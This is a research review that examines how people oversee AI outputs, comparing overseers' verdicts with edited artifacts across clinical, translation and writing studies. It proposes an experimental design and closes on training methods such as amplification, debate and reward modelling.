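*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary spreadsheet agent with one that paused after each important step, explained its formula and let the user correct it. Each of the 16 participants used both. With the step-by-step agent, they found an average of 2.12 problems per session, versus 1.75 with the ordinary agent, and explained more fully what the agent had done. But the spreadsheets were about equally good. Participants completed 53% of the required subtasks with the step-by-step agent and 50% with the ordinary one.

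Participants nevertheless trusted the step-by-step agent more, and one said they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. Yet the average session ended with nearly half of the subtasks unfinished or wrong.

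## Does an overseer's editing improve the output?

To find out what the overseer's editing added, a grader has to score both the model's draft and the edited version. A good final document doesn't show that the overseer improved it, because the draft may have been just as good.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with doctors in 60 simulated consultations, with actors as the patients. Google's g-AMIE, a medical chat system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked each patient about their symptoms and history but was not allowed to give any diagnosis or advice. It then wrote a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor read the conversation, edited the note and message as she saw fit, and either sent the message or asked for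 a follow-up consultation.

Two comparison groups conducted the same consultations under the same rules. One consisted of early-career doctors, and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. The overseeing doctors did not know whether g-AMIE or a person had written each draft. Independent doctors then graded the overseers' decisions and both versions of the notes.

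| Who wrote the draft | Edits improved the diagnoses | Overall quality good after oversight | Overseer's decision good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g-AMIE | 6.7% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| Early-career doctors | 20.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 16.7% | 43.3% | 28.3% |

Overseers' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases (6.7%), made them worse in 13 (21.7%) and left them about as good as before in 43. If edits that made a difference had been equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 5% of the time. The harm may therefore be partly due to chance, but these results don't suggest that editing helped.

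One reason is that g-AMIE's drafts had less to correct. g-AMIE listed the right diagnosis first in 81.7% of its cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The break-even condition implies that editing is less likely to improve drafts this good.

Across all three groups, the overseers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed. They added urgent referrals, removed details the patient had never mentioned, and shortened g-AMIE's long notes, often by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis. Removing an invented symptom makes a note safer even if the list of diagnoses stays the same, so the diagnostic grade doesn't measure all of the benefit. But the graders saw no clear gain in the notes' accuracy or readability either.

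Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the overseers and the graders had different standards. Some overseers edited with the patient in mind, others with the next doctor or the billing department in mind. Doctors also learned to value short notes when people wrote all of them, and brevity may be a poor guide to the quality of an AI system's notes. If this is right, some of the apparent damage was disagreement about what a note is for.

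### Why the same study gives two answers

After oversight, the graders approved of the overall quality in 68.3% of g-AMIE cases but of the overseer's decision in only 50.0%. The overall grade covered the conversation with the patient, the note before and after editing, and the overseer's decision. Since g-AMIE had produced most of this material, a case could earn a good grade even if the overseer had contributed little. The decision grade was for what the overseer did with the draft. When the graders disapproved of the decision, they usually objected that the overseer had not edited the notes appropriately.

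The decision grade is the closest thing in this study to a verdict score, although it also covers the editing. The overseers sent 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without changes. (Coincidentally, editing also failed to improve the diagnoses in 93.3% of cases.) The software may have caused some of the decisions that graders disliked. In interviews, overseers complained that it gave them too few ways to contact a patient or arrange more urgent care, so a doctor could have judged a case correctly but had no good option to choose.

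The two grades also rank the human groups differently. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants score higher than early-career doctors on overall quality but lower on the overseers' decisions. The gaps are only five and seven cases, so this may be chance. Still, a clinic that used these results to decide which group should interview patients would choose a different group depending on which grade it used.

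Neither grade means the overseers are useless. Someone has to take responsibility for the treatment, and reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the 68.3% mostly reflects the quality of g-AMIE's work, so it is not a good measure of how well doctors can supervise the system.

### Translators and planted errors

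Editing clearly helped in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a machine translation study with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them did the main editing, correcting Italian or Dutch machine translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts. Twelve others graded a sample of the results by marking the errors in each segment, a short stretch of text, then scoring it from 0 to 100.

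The researchers wanted to know whether highlighting suspicious words would help the editors, and compared four conditions:

- no highlights
- highlights from a program trained on errors that people had marked in other translations
- highlights where the translation model itself had been uncertain
- highlights where at least two of three other translators had changed the text, as an approximation of ideal help

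The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of these errors than translators without them, but the segments' overall quality barely differed between conditions.

There are two likely reasons. Even without highlights, editing had already brought most translations close to the highest possible score, which left little room for improvement. Critical errors were also rare, with only 13 in 413 segments. Suppose each was in a different segment and lowered that segment's score by 50 points, and highlights led the translators to fix one more error in every five. The average over all segments would rise by only 0.3 points, even if one of those fixes corrected a changed number that could lead a reader to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

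The translators mostly said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. They judged the effect of the help as poorly as the programmers did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

A computed quality score would have been misleading too. Sarti and colleagues also scored the translations with XCOMET, a program that estimates translation quality. Editing did not improve the XCOMET scores on the medical abstracts, whereas the professional graders found large improvements.

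### Editing scientific abstracts

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses computed scores as its only evidence of quality. The researchers analysed keystroke records from 869 sessions in which people edited abstracts of computer science papers. Some people received the published abstract, and others received a version that an AI model had written for the same paper. The researchers calculated 25 properties of the text as it changed and grouped them into five scores. One score covers how clearly the sentences express who is doing what, and another covers how well neighbouring sentences connect.

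Edits raised the scores of weak passages and, on average, lowered the scores of passages that started in the top quarter. These effects roughly cancelled out over whole abstracts. The AI-written abstracts became more concise but less clear about who was doing what, and no other change was statistically significant.

People's edits improved weak writing and made strong writing worse, but this doesn't by itself show that they are good at repairing the one and bad at leaving the other alone. We would expect much the same pattern from an editor with no skill, because almost any rewording of a passage with an unusually low or high score is likely to bring it closer to the average. Language models also raised the weakest abstracts to about average and made the best ones worse. Comparing the edits with random rewording would help to show how much of the effect comes from the editors' judgement.

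The scores also don't measure whether an abstract is true. If an editor changed a reported improvement from 15% to 50%, the five scores would stay almost the same, although the abstract would be seriously wrong. Da Silva's results are therefore evidence about style, and only as far as the chosen properties capture good style.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which human experts graded the edited abstracts. They voted to accept or reject each one without knowing where it came from, and the editors had an incentive to get theirs accepted. The reviewers treated AI-written and human-written abstracts about the same, but their votes correlated with the number of edits. When the editors knew the source, careful stylistic changes to AI-written abstracts were associated with a higher chance of acceptance.

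The correlation between editing and acceptance looks more favourable to editing than the computed scores do. But the editors chose how much to change, so we can't tell from the correlation whether their edits caused the acceptances. A conscientious editor may make more careful changes and also be better at avoiding mistakes.

People's edits also depended on what they believed about the draft. Da Silva and colleagues found that, among editors with a master's degree or higher, learning that an abstract was AI-written lowered the share of restructuring edits by 16 percentage points and raised the share that only swapped words or phrases by 19 points. The abstracts were the same, so we can't treat every edit as a response to a fault in the text.

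### Correcting dictated medical notes

The most impressive improvement comes from medical dictation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures appear in a passage about clinicians who edit and approve AI drafts, so readers may assume that clinicians did all the correcting.

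*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated at two American healthcare organisations in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcription of the recording.

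| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's review | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of notes with serious errors fell by 121, with 106 of those corrected at the transcriptionist's stage and 15 at the doctor's. The doctors still removed about half of the serious errors that reached them. But they were checking text that the transcriptionists had already corrected, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with the raw drafts. This matters for newer AI note-taking tools, where the clinician is usually the only person who checks the draft.

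Unlike most overseers of AI systems, the transcriptionists had a recording to check the draft against. When the software wrote that a patient was 70 years old, they could play the recording and hear "17". They then knew both that the draft was wrong and what it should say, so finding an error and fixing it were nearly the same task.

Doctors sometimes left even obvious gaps in the notes they reviewed. When a transcriptionist could not make out a word, they left a marked blank, so the doctor only had to supply the word. Sixteen signed notes still contained these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

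Newer tools are harder to check in another way, because they summarise a conversation between clinician and patient and are supposed to leave most of the words out. O'Kane and colleagues point out that omissions may be especially difficult to notice, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. A word-for-word comparison with the recording would reveal hundreds of omissions, nearly all of them harmless.

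### Messages to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors saw 18 fictional patient messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit the drafts before "sending" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

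According to a summary by epocrates, doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty draft replies unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply with an error in it. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

If these ranges apply to each faulty draft separately, as they appear to, then 7 to 9 doctors sent a given draft unedited and another 4 to 8 edited it but left the error in. Some of those edits probably improved the tone of a message that still gave dangerous advice. Counting every edit as a spotted error would therefore greatly overstate how often the doctors spotted errors.

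The doctors' editing was still better than no editing, provided that they didn't add errors to any of the good drafts. Errors affected 22% of the drafts, and the doctors corrected between a quarter and a third of these, which would leave 14–17% of the sent messages faulty. The published summaries cover only the faulty drafts, so we can't tell how many errors the doctors introduced into the other 14.

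Some studies of patient messages are more encouraging. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which 13 retina specialists assessed answers to 21 questions about eye disease. Answers from specialists working with GPT-4 were rated higher in quality than those from specialists alone or from several models alone. The questions came from the specialists' own narrow field, which probably made it easier for them to see what a draft lacked. A quality rating is also a broader test than a search for planted errors, since a clearer or more complete reply can earn a higher rating.

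In another study from the review, about 7% of GPT-4's draft messages to cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. An improvement in average quality is weak evidence that doctors catch those few drafts.

Simulations may also miss how doctors protect patients by ignoring a poor draft and writing their own reply. Clinicians could do this in three early hospital trials that Hu and colleagues summarise, where they initially used only 12–20% of the available drafts. An experiment that followed every message to the end would count such a reply as a rewrite, but a study of edited drafts would leave it out.

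### Decisions and written work

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

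On decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI team did worse than the better partner working alone by 0.27 standard deviations. On creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended, the team did better by 0.19. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the true effect there could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to +0.48.

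The experimenters graded the team's final output in both cases, so the difference may come from the task rather than from what they graded. When the options are fixed, overruling the AI when it is right always makes the answer wrong, whereas a needless edit to written work may do no harm.

An overseer with the same judgement could easily lower the score on one task and raise it on another, depending on what her changes do to the output. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and she catches 60% of its errors but wrongly suspects 20% of its sound outputs. If the task is a choice between two options and she switches every answer she suspects, the score falls from 90% to 78%. If it is a written task on which she repairs half of the errors she catches and damages a tenth of the sound outputs she suspects, the score rises from 90% to 91.2%.

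A strong rival explanation, however, is that the result depends on which partner is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the human-AI team outperformed the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the human, and fell 0.54 short when it was the AI. This difference is larger than the one between decision and creation tasks. If the AI was the stronger partner in 73% of the decision results and 27% of the creation results, this effect alone would produce the averages they found, −0.27 and +0.19, without any separate effect of task type.

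These percentages are hypothetical, and the calculation doesn't account for differences in weight between studies. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed each factor separately, so their published averages can't distinguish the factors' effects. But they released their data, so someone could compare decision and creation tasks using only the experiments where the AI was stronger. That comparison might be imprecise because there are so few creation results.

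Newer evidence suggests that the AI does have a bigger lead on decision tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about people working with generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, it clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two were about equal on creation tasks. Teams again did worse than the better partner, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. This average comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

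One experiment in the 2024 analysis shows how much the relative ability of people and AI can matter when the type of grade stays the same. Participants classified hotel reviews as real or fake and identified birds in photographs, using the same interface and an AI system that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, below the AI. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, above both. The researchers graded a simple choice in both tasks, so the type of grade can't explain why the team beat the AI only on the birds.

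The results of the editing studies are similar. Clinical notes are open-ended, but experienced doctors did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses, which were already better than those of the early-career doctors. Transcriptionists greatly improved the dictated notes because they could hear what the doctor had said and understood it better than the software did. An overseer has more ways to help with free-form work than with a multiple-choice question, but she still has to know something that the model got wrong.

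The type of grade could still explain part of the difference in gain between decision tasks and creation tasks. To measure its effect, an experimenter could show the same model output to two randomly assigned groups. One group would choose between the model's figure for the cost of a pipe and an alternative, while the other would write in the correct figure. Because both groups would see the same errors, any difference in gain would have to come from the form of the answer.

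## How can one experiment grade both the verdict and the artifact?

An experiment can score both the verdict and the artifact if the overseer gives her verdict before she can edit the work, and experts grade the work before and after her edits. Some studies have done part of this. In the g-AMIE study, doctors graded clinical notes before and after editing, and Sarti and colleagues planted errors in translations before professionals edited them. Neither study recorded a verdict before the editing.

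*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closest on the verdict side. Its 214 participants received five writing tasks, such as reorganising council minutes, each with a plan and a draft from an AI model. They rated how ready the output was to use, and most then answered a question designed to make them think about the plan. Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it.

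The researchers planted one error in each of three plans and checked whether the feedback mentioned it. This gave them a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. But nobody edited a draft or wrote one without the model, so the study has no artifact score.

### Verdict first, then editing

For the report on water mains, a combined experiment could run as follows:

1. The officer reads the model's report with the editing tools switched off. She marks it "sound" or "flawed", rates her confidence, and lists the errors she has found. For each error, she gives the right figure if she knows it.
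2. The software locks these answers and opens the report for editing.
3. She edits the report and gives a reason for each change: correcting an error on her list, correcting one she has only just noticed, adding something she knows, or improving the style.
4. She says whether her final version is ready to send.
5. Experts grade the model's version and the officer's version without knowing which is which.

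The error list shows whether she flagged the report for a good reason. If she writes that the pipe cost is wrong but leaves the correction blank, and the final report still has the wrong cost, she found the error and couldn't fix it. People also notice errors while they edit, because rewording a sentence means reading it closely. The experimenter should count errors found this way separately, since fixing them improves the artifact but they were not part of the verdict.

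Step 3 needs a rule for what counts as one change. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines an "atomic edit" as the smallest change that comes from a single intention. If the officer corrects the leakage figure and then a total that depends on it, she has made one atomic edit in two places.

### Comparison groups

| Comparison | How to get it | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
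| Model alone | Experts grade the unedited reports. | The final reports are good only because the drafts were. |
| Always accepting | The experimenter calculates the scores of someone who marks every report "sound" and edits nothing. | The verdict score is high only because most drafts are sound. |
| Working from scratch | Other officers write the reports without the model. | The officers would have done just as well without the model. |
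| Judging without editing | Other officers give verdicts and know that they can't edit. | The prospect of editing changed the verdicts. |

An officer who knows she will have to fix whatever she flags has a reason to flag less. She may also write a shorter error list if she expects to correct the text herself in a few minutes. Comparing officers who can edit with the group that can't would reveal either effect.

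Adding a comparison with work done from scratch takes the most resources, but it can change how we interpret the results. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. Thirty novices described five short videos, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. The drafts came either from a bare prompt or from a better system that followed professional guidelines.

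Both drafts left out an instruction to add baking powder that appeared on screen in a cooking video. Of the novices who worked from scratch, 14 of 16 included the instruction, compared with 5 of 8 who edited the better draft and 1 of 6 who edited the weaker one. The drafts probably drew people's attention away from something they would otherwise have noticed, but the groups were small and this is only one omission.

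### Why an edit is a poor stand-in for a verdict

Researchers could save time by skipping the verdict and treating every edited report as "flawed" and every unedited one as "sound". But many edits have nothing to do with errors. *Editing with AI* (2025) analyses 84 corrections that doctors made to AI-written answers to patients. Only 27 dealt with incorrect or ambiguous content, while 63 removed redundant detail, 43 added something and 9 reworded the text. (Some corrections must belong to several groups, since these counts add up to more than 84.)

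The novices in the audio-description study deleted 719 passages from the drafts. According to Do and colleagues, 83% of these repeated a nearby description and only 3% were untrue. Some logged changes probably weren't decisions, because the software set the video to pause for a passage whenever somebody edited its text, and people did not always switch this back.

An edit can also contain information that the model never had. Jeong and colleagues studied clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical visits. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one edit unsupported by the model's input. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one researcher confirmed 80% of a sample of just 20, so the estimate is rough. Still, a doctor who adds a detail from an unrecorded conversation isn't necessarily objecting to how the model summarised the recorded one.

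If the officer rewrites the paragraph on leakage and the wrong figure disappears, she may have spotted the error or may have dropped the sentence without noticing it. Editing a faulty passage doesn't show that she saw the fault. One novice added a missing action to a description of the film *Tangled* but kept the draft's vague "the woman" for Rapunzel, the main character.

Unedited text is just as ambiguous. For an origami video, the better draft gave a turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90. Only one of 13 editors corrected this, and the editing log doesn't show whether the other 12 misjudged the angle or never checked it. A recorded verdict of "sound" would at least show that the editor had approved the text, though perhaps without reading it carefully.

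People also differ in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorts 207 clinicians by how they edited AI-drafted notes. The 28 heavy editors removed an average of 133 everyday terms, and the 175 moderate editors removed about 17. If we treated the amount of editing as a verdict on the draft, we would conclude that the heavy editors had received much worse drafts, but they may just prefer to restructure everything.

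### Measuring how much the overseer changed

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the common measures in research on AI-drafted replies to patients. But it doesn't show whether a change improved the text. Correcting "45 degrees" to "90 degrees" gives the same distance as changing a correct "90 degrees" to "45 degrees".

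Do and colleagues developed a richer measure because an audio describer can also change when a passage plays, whether the video pauses for it, and whose voice reads it. For each passage, they calculate how much of the AI's version remains:

*R* = 0.45 × text + 0.45 × timing + 0.05 × pausing + 0.05 × voice.

Each component runs from 0 (completely changed) to 1 (unchanged). The text component combines software estimates for wording (weighted 0.5), meaning (0.4) and style (0.1). Deleted passages score 0, and passages added by a person count as entirely human. The AI's share of the whole description is the average weighted by word count, and the rest is the human contribution.

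The origami correction shows the limits of this measure. Changing "turn the paper 45 degrees" to "turn the paper 90 degrees" alters 2 of 25 characters, an edit distance of 8%. If that instruction were its own passage and the software detected no change in meaning or style, the human contribution would be 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.08, or 1.8%. The correction would score higher on the richer measure than on edit distance only if the software rated the change in meaning at more than about a third. Deleting a harmless repetition of the same length would count as 100%.

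Do and colleagues support their measure by showing that it tracks the time people spent on a description slightly better than edit distance does, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.68. But time spent indicates effort rather than improvement. The average human contribution was 33% with the weaker drafts and 7% with the better ones, mainly because the better drafts needed less work. A contribution score is therefore useful for crediting volunteers, but it can't replace the verdict or the expert grades.

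Other researchers use the similarity between the model's text and the final text as a sign of reliance. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people wrote plans and could ask for AI advice. 53% of the plans by people who asked were more than 80% similar to the advice, compared with 5% of the plans by people who declined it.

Similarity scores need a baseline, because two people who answer the same question will write similar things anyway. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story, with and without an AI suggestion. They measured how similar in meaning the answers were to the suggestion, even when the writers had not seen it. The unassisted answers scored 0.64 and the assisted ones 0.68, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had checked that the suggestions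 were accurate, so adopting them was not necessarily a mistake.

### Borrowing from research on reliance

Studies of AI advice commonly ask a person a question, show her the AI's advice and then ask her again. Her first answer shows what she thought without the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind.

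Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures that compare a person's answers before and after she sees the AI's advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switched to the right answer when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she kept her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because it is then impossible to tell whether she relied on the advice or on herself.

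In one experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Some saw only the AI's advice, and others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that people shown advice without highlighted words gave up a right answer in 28% of cases, almost the same rate at which they gave up a wrong one. They seem to have been reluctant to switch, whatever the quality of the advice. With highlighted words, people gave up a right answer in 31% of cases and a wrong one in 39%, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

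The overall score can hide this too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points, but the rate at which people overrode wrong advice did not change significantly (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

To use this method on written work, the experimenter can ask the officer to estimate the age of the oldest pipes, the yearly leakage and the cost of new pipe before she sees the model's report. Each claim then has three values: her estimate, the model's figure and the figure in the final report. If she correctly put the leakage at 20%, but the model's report and the final report both have 12%, she relied on the model when she should have trusted herself.

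With written answers, the person and the model can also disagree and both be wrong, which can't happen when there are only two options. Suppose the officer puts the pipe cost at £200 per metre, the model writes £150, and the true cost is £180. If she then looks up the cost and writes £180, she hasn't relied on the model or on her first answer, so her success counts towards neither of Schemmer's measures. An experimenter should report these cases separately, because oversight has produced a correct answer that neither the person nor the model had at the start.

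*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) objects that such measures don't suit generative AI at all, because people work on a text with the model over many rounds. There is no single piece of advice to accept or reject, and the quality of the result is open to interpretation. The objection is a good one for a report's structure or emphasis. But a leakage figure has a right answer, and the experimenter can record what the officer believed before and after.

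*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on the model and not getting the desired result. This definition needs no first answer and is easy to apply to written work, but it doesn't separate judging the model's output from repairing it. If the officer knows that the pipe cost is wrong, can't find the right one, and sends the report with a warning, she could still count as overreliant.

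### An example with 40 reports

Suppose the officer completes the procedure for 40 reports, of which 16 are flawed and 24 are sound. The figures are invented.

| Model's report and officer's verdict | Reports | Edited | Sound after editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed, flagged for a real error | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Flawed, flagged only for figures that were right | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Flawed, passed | 4 | 3 | 1 |
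| Sound, flagged | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Sound, passed | 18 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 31 | 27 |

The rates follow from the table:

- Hit rate: she flagged 12 of the 16 flawed reports, or 75%.
- False-alarm rate: she flagged 6 of the 24 sound reports, or 25%.
- Repair rate: her editing made 6 of the 12 flagged flawed reports sound, or 50%.
- Damage rate: it made 2 of the 6 flagged sound reports flawed, or 33%.
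- Verdict score: 30 of her 40 verdicts were right, or 75%.
- Artifact score: 27 of the 40 final reports are sound, or 67.5%.

Someone who accepted everything would score 60% on both the verdicts and the final reports. If other officers produced 14 sound reports from scratch, or 35%, the officer and the model together did better than either alone.

The officer also edited 13 reports that she had passed. She fixed an error in one, and she introduced an error into each of two others while improving the style. The earlier formula for the artifact score counts only edits to reports she flagged, so it gives 28 sound reports instead of the actual 27.

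Nine of the 16 flawed reports were still flawed at the end. The error lists show that in three of these she had named a real error but did not fix the report. In the other six she had not named any real error, so help with finding errors would probably benefit her more than help with fixing them.

If the experimenter had only the editing log and counted all 31 edited reports as flagged, the officer would appear to suspect nearly every report, with a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 67%. Her verdict score would drop from 75% to 57.5%.

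Forty reports are too few to show that her editing helped. She fixed seven flawed reports and introduced flaws into four sound ones, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time. The experimenter would need about 380 reports for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

### What the design costs

Asking the officer for a verdict first may change how she edits. If she lists errors, she may edit more thoroughly than in her normal work because she has a list of things to fix. She may also hesitate to change a report that she has just called sound. Raees and Papangelis class "cognitive forcing", making people stop and think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved reliance. If a verdict question works the same way, the experiment will overstate how well people oversee models in practice.

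Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts of this kind on written work, but their results are hard to interpret. People who had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer flawed outputs than people who had to imagine a step going wrong, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but the analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks ranked it last. That analysis also reversed the order of easy and hard tasks, so the researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round.

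An experimenter can measure how asking for a verdict affects the editing by randomly assigning some officers to edit without giving one first. If their final reports are about as good as the others', asking for a verdict probably had little effect on the editing. The same check works for the estimates officers make before they see the report.

The experimenter knows exactly where planted errors are, but they may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues tried to make theirs plausible and put a different type of error in each flawed plan. In the audio-description study, where the errors were the model's own, editors corrected a fold that the draft wrongly called diagonal, but nearly all missed the 45-degree turn. Planted errors that resembled the diagonal fold would make the same editors look much more careful.

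Researchers can also get enough flawed items without planting any, by selecting more of the AI's real mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues' AI judged 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This requires a large pool of outputs that experts have already graded, which is expensive for long reports.

If one time limit covers both checking and fixing, an officer who writes a careful error list has less time to correct the report, so her verdict score may rise while her artifact score falls. Separate limits prevent this, but then the experimenter divides the time, which the officer would normally do herself. A short limit may also produce poor data. Welzel and Vincent tried one in a five-person pilot and got brief, superficial answers, though their instructions had also asked for short ones.

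Giving everyone the same time limit is especially unfair to people who work from scratch. In the audio-description study, which had no strict limit, describing a simple video took an average of 38 minutes from scratch, 30 with the weaker draft and 14 with the better one. A 20-minute limit would give most people with the better draft enough time but stop many people working from scratch before they finished, making the model seem more helpful than it was.

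## What can a model be trained on: the artifact, the verdict or the edit?

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model on the council officer's work. It could use her final reports as *demonstrations* for the model to imitate. It could use her verdicts as rewards, so that the model learns to write reports she would call sound. Or it could pair each report she edited with the original and train the model to prefer her version.

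Which overseer is most useful depends on what the laboratory trains the model on. For each of the three hypothetical overseers from earlier, whose model gets 30% of its outputs wrong, the laboratory could train on all of her final artifacts or only on the unedited outputs that she passed.

| Overseer | Final artifacts that are sound | Outputs she passes | Passed outputs that are sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
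| Mixed | 77.6% | 68% | 82% |
| Finder | 72.5% | 68% | 98% |
| Rewriter | 87% | 0% | – |

The finder's artifacts are barely better than the model's own work, but her verdicts can be used to select examples that are almost all sound. The rewriter passes nothing, so only her artifacts are useful for training.

Training only on approved outputs leaves out many of the hardest tasks, because the rejected outputs are often attempts at them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this problem with computer code. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade code examples for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. The trained model's benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult problems. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed, and got its best results with those included. The grader here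 was a model, but a human overseer who only accepts or rejects outputs would remove difficult problems in the same way.

### Imitating the overseer or satisfying her

Researchers proposed both approaches in 2018. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described *iterated amplification*, which works as follows:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard for her and splits it into subquestions.
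2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions, and she combines their answers into a final one.
3. The model learns to predict her final answer directly from the original question.
4. The improved model helps her with the next questions, and the cycle repeats.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version "imitative amplification". The model is trained on the artifact that it and a person produce together, and the person never has to give a verdict on the model's own answer to the whole question. The method works only if the two together do better than the model alone. Doctors who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses did not do better than g-AMIE alone.

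Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. A hand-written program took the person's place. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment shows that imitation can work without an answer key if something splits the questions well. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show whether people can split real tasks this way.

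Bowman and colleagues also suggested training on artifacts, in their case the outputs of a human-AI team. They said this would require enough human-model interactions and a large enough underlying model.

In debate, by contrast, the judge's verdict is the reward. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), two copies of a model train against each other to win that verdict. The judge doesn't need to know how to find the answer. If she can compare two holiday destinations, for example, one debater can name the best place and the other can try to name a better one, so two statements are enough however many destinations there are. Amplification requires somebody to organise rounds of comparisons, and the number of rounds grows with the number of destinations.

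Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also use the person's evaluation. They train a *reward model*, a program that predicts her feedback, and then train an agent to get high scores from it. When the work is too difficult for her to evaluate alone, she gets help from agents trained the same way on easier tasks, a method called *recursive reward modelling*. To judge a novel, she might have one agent summarise the plot and another check how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes by the assisting agents would grow from one stage to the next.

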